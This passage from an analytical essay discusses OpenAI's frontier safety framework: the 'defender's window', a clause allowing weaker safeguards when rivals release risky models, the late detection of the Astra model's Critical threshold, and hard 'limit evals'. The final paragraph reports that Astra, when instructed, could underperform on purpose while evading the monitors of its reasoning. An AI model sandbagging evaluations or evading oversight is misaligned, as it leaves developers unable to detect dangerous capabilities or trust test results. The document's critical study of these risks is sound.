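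OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the current period a "defender's window" and urges governments to put advanced AI in defenders' hands before hacking ability spreads. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such models, but the argument is sound as long as defenders repair systems faster than attackers catch up. A few months is enough to fix many individual flaws, but probably not to replace every old system that nobody can update.

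Competition could also weaken safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, OpenAI allows itself to reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict limits on one model achieve little when people can get the same help from another. But a developer deciding whether to relax its own limits has a commercial interest in the outcome.

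Another objection is that developers may notice a threshold only when a model has reached it. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it first warned that Astra might have reached that level. Twelve days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

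OpenAI did better to act as soon as it could not rule out the danger than to wait for proof, but this left it little time to build and test safeguards. Karnofsky had foreseen part of this problem. Easy tests are reassuring while models fail them, but once models pass, the tests cannot show how close the real danger is. He proposed preparing much harder "limit evals" in advance, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passed, developers should assume that it might well have the dangerous ability and act accordingly. Such tests are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial, which tested only some of the steps, took eight weeks in the laboratory, twice as long as OpenAI had between its first warning about Astra and the release.

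Thresholds also depend on models doing their best when tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules, and nobody has shown that it hides hazardous skills unprompted. But a model that did could cross a threshold without its developer noticing.
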